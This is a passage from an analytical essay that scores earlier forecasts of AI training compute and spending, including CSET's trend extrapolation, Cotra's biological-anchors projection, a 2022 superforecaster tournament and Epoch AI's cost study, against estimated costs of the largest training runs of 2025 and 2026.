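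The CSET report reached a similar result from chip supply. It estimated that 35 million AI processors a year were going into data centres. By December 2025, training a model on the trend line would need all of them running continuously for three years. The estimate was probably far too high, because it treated data centres' 37% share of Nvidia's revenue as their share of its chips, and data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips. But a tenfold error would again shift the date by only a year.

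That hypothetical model would have used about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used about 3,000 times less.

### Where Lohn and Musser were right

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. It had already broken, as GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. Even the trillion-parameter model for which Nvidia had published an estimate would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021. AlphaGo Zero was unusual, with about 60 times the compute that the trend gives when extended back to October 2017.

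They were also right that anyone was unlikely to soon spend as much on one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. No known training run has come close to that amount, $13 billion. At constant prices, a run on the trend line would have cost about $8 trillion at the end of 2025. All US spending on AI compute that year came to $219 billion, according to *Import AI 459*, an issue of an AI newsletter.

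The CSET report argued that tenfold growth couldn't last, but it didn't estimate what rate would follow. It said only that growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly." Two of its conclusions depended on that missing rate. It expected future progress to come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute, and it advised governments to put more of their effort into training researchers. In the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest known training run rose about 1,600-fold, or more than 4× a year.

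The same calculation with 5× annual growth would have been much less alarming. Starting from $1.65 million for GPT-3, the cost of the largest run would exceed US GDP in late 2030 at constant prices, or in about 2033 if chips became 1.4× cheaper each year. The method gives an end date for any exponential trend, so the date is only as reliable as the assumed growth rate.

CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* kept the same outlook. It correctly observed that compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, but it also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. US spending on AI compute instead rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.

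The cost conversion was also wrong, though this mattered less. Lohn and Musser calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. That much computation is about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than for Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million. Their price per operation was about five times too high for 2025.

Lohn and Musser used cloud prices, which Cottier and colleagues found to give costs about twice as high as the method Cottier's team preferred. The price of computing then fell faster than in any of the cases Lohn and Musser considered. Lohn and Musser also assumed that chips always run at full speed, which made their estimates too low. They thought $4.6 million was probably a better figure for GPT-3 than their own $1.65 million.

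Their estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was more accurate than the trend line. They assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used a scaling law to estimate the compute at about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the actual figure at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The trend line would have given roughly 80 times Epoch AI's figure by GPT-4's release.

No training run has cost anything like US GDP, so the outcome falls outside Lohn and Musser's range of June 2026 to May 2027. This shouldn't count as a miss, because they offered the dates to show that the trend was impossible. The mistake was in the trend, which they had borrowed.

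### What the largest runs of 2025 and 2026 cost

Cotra's projection is about spending, so scoring it requires estimates of what recent runs cost. These are few and uneven:

| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $400 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $490 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $580–920 million |

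The GPT-4.5 cost is an Epoch AI estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Takeoff speeds update* cited it and noted that one run may take only around 5% of a company's compute budget, which the commenter's own AI scenario had not assumed.

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, since they imply that OpenAI paid more than six times as much per operation as xAI did a few months later. The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low, or the two costs cover different things. The figure for Grok 4 seems more reliable, since renting the same chip-hours at the prices Denain and Wu assume would have cost $370 million to $740 million.

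The range for GPT-6 Astra is a rough calculation from its compute. The high end assumes the same cost per operation as Grok 4, and the low end assumes that price-performance improved by 1.49× a year in the fourteen months between the two models. Two 2026 estimates are somewhat lower, at about $500 million (Bengio and colleagues) and $400 million (Poleg). All of these estimates cover only models that outsiders know about.

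### Cotra's spending projection

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. It multiplied two projections:

*compute of the largest run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar*

In Cotra's central case, as Hadshar describes it, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year. Cotra's conservative starting value was $300 million.

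Grok 4's cost of $490 million falls between the two. Cotra's figures are in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the comparable cost is around $400 million. Her central estimate was therefore about two and a half times too high, a small error for a five-year forecast made when the largest known training run had cost less than $5 million.

The central estimate might have been right, because Cotra was forecasting all completed runs, including those that companies never release. She thought the largest of these would cost 2 to 8 times as much as the largest published run. A secret run that cost twice as much as Grok 4's is possible, but there is no public evidence of one. In 2022 Cotra lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

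The growth rate is harder to score. Cotra's projected doubling every two years equals growth of 1.41× a year. From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the estimated cost of the largest known run grew between 1.15× and 1.7× a year, which is consistent with that projection. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. If final training runs keep their share of that spending, they will soon cost more than Cotra projected.

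Cotra's central case from 2020 is now close to a conservative scenario, since it has a training run costing only about $5.7 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's conservative scenario has a $30 billion cluster. If a run is charged for half a year of the cluster's use, following Cottier and colleagues' method, it would cost about $5 billion. The same method gives about $32 billion for a run on the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's median scenario.

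The ceiling on spending for a single training run, 1% of US GDP or about $300 billion, hasn't mattered yet. On Cotra's central path, spending would reach it in the early 2040s. As a share of GDP, the ceiling is higher than the peak yearly budget of the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or of NASA during Apollo (0.8%).

### Two errors that cancelled out

Cotra's other input was the amount of compute a dollar would buy. Her 2020 value for 2025 was about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Grok 4's estimates imply about 10¹⁸, two and a half times as much. Cotra had therefore expected developers to spend too much and get too little for it:

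*$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

The projected compute was within about 20% of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but both inputs to the projection were wrong by more than a factor of two. Checking only the compute would have missed those errors.

In August 2022 Cotra raised the value to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, for three reasons that Hadshar lists. Nvidia's newer A100 chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful as the V100 she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half. Each reason was sensible, but together they made the value too high. With it, even her conservative spending figure of $300 million would have bought about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used.

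Hadshar expected the revised value to be more accurate than a lower forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷ from a 2022 tournament, and based this on Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance at the time. The lower forecast was closer when judged by Grok 4's cost, which includes servers and networking.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Many forecasters now think even 2040 is too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that her forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, and attributes the difference mainly to her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She estimated 30% a year, and the later estimate is 200%. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition and had warned that she had spent the least time on it. With all factors combined, she expected effective compute to grow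 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×, a gap of more than 200-fold over five years.

### Forecasts that expected much less

The tournament that produced the lower price forecast also covered spending. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and about 30 superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, answered the compute questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $40 million.

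The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, which would bring it to about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025. According to Hadshar, many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. This is the opposite of OpenAI's mistake in 2018, and it was the worse mistake for forecasting spending. Spending reached the superforecasters' 2050 figure 25 years early, whereas Cotra's estimate of the level of spending was off by a factor of two or three.

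The closest forecast came from *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, a 2023 Epoch AI study. It put the cost of the largest run in 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's cost falls well within that interval, though the upper end is 27 times the lower. Extending the past trend gave a run costing more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP at the time, by 2032. The study forecast, partly on intuition, that cost growth would slow to about 1.6× a year, which moved the date to 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062.
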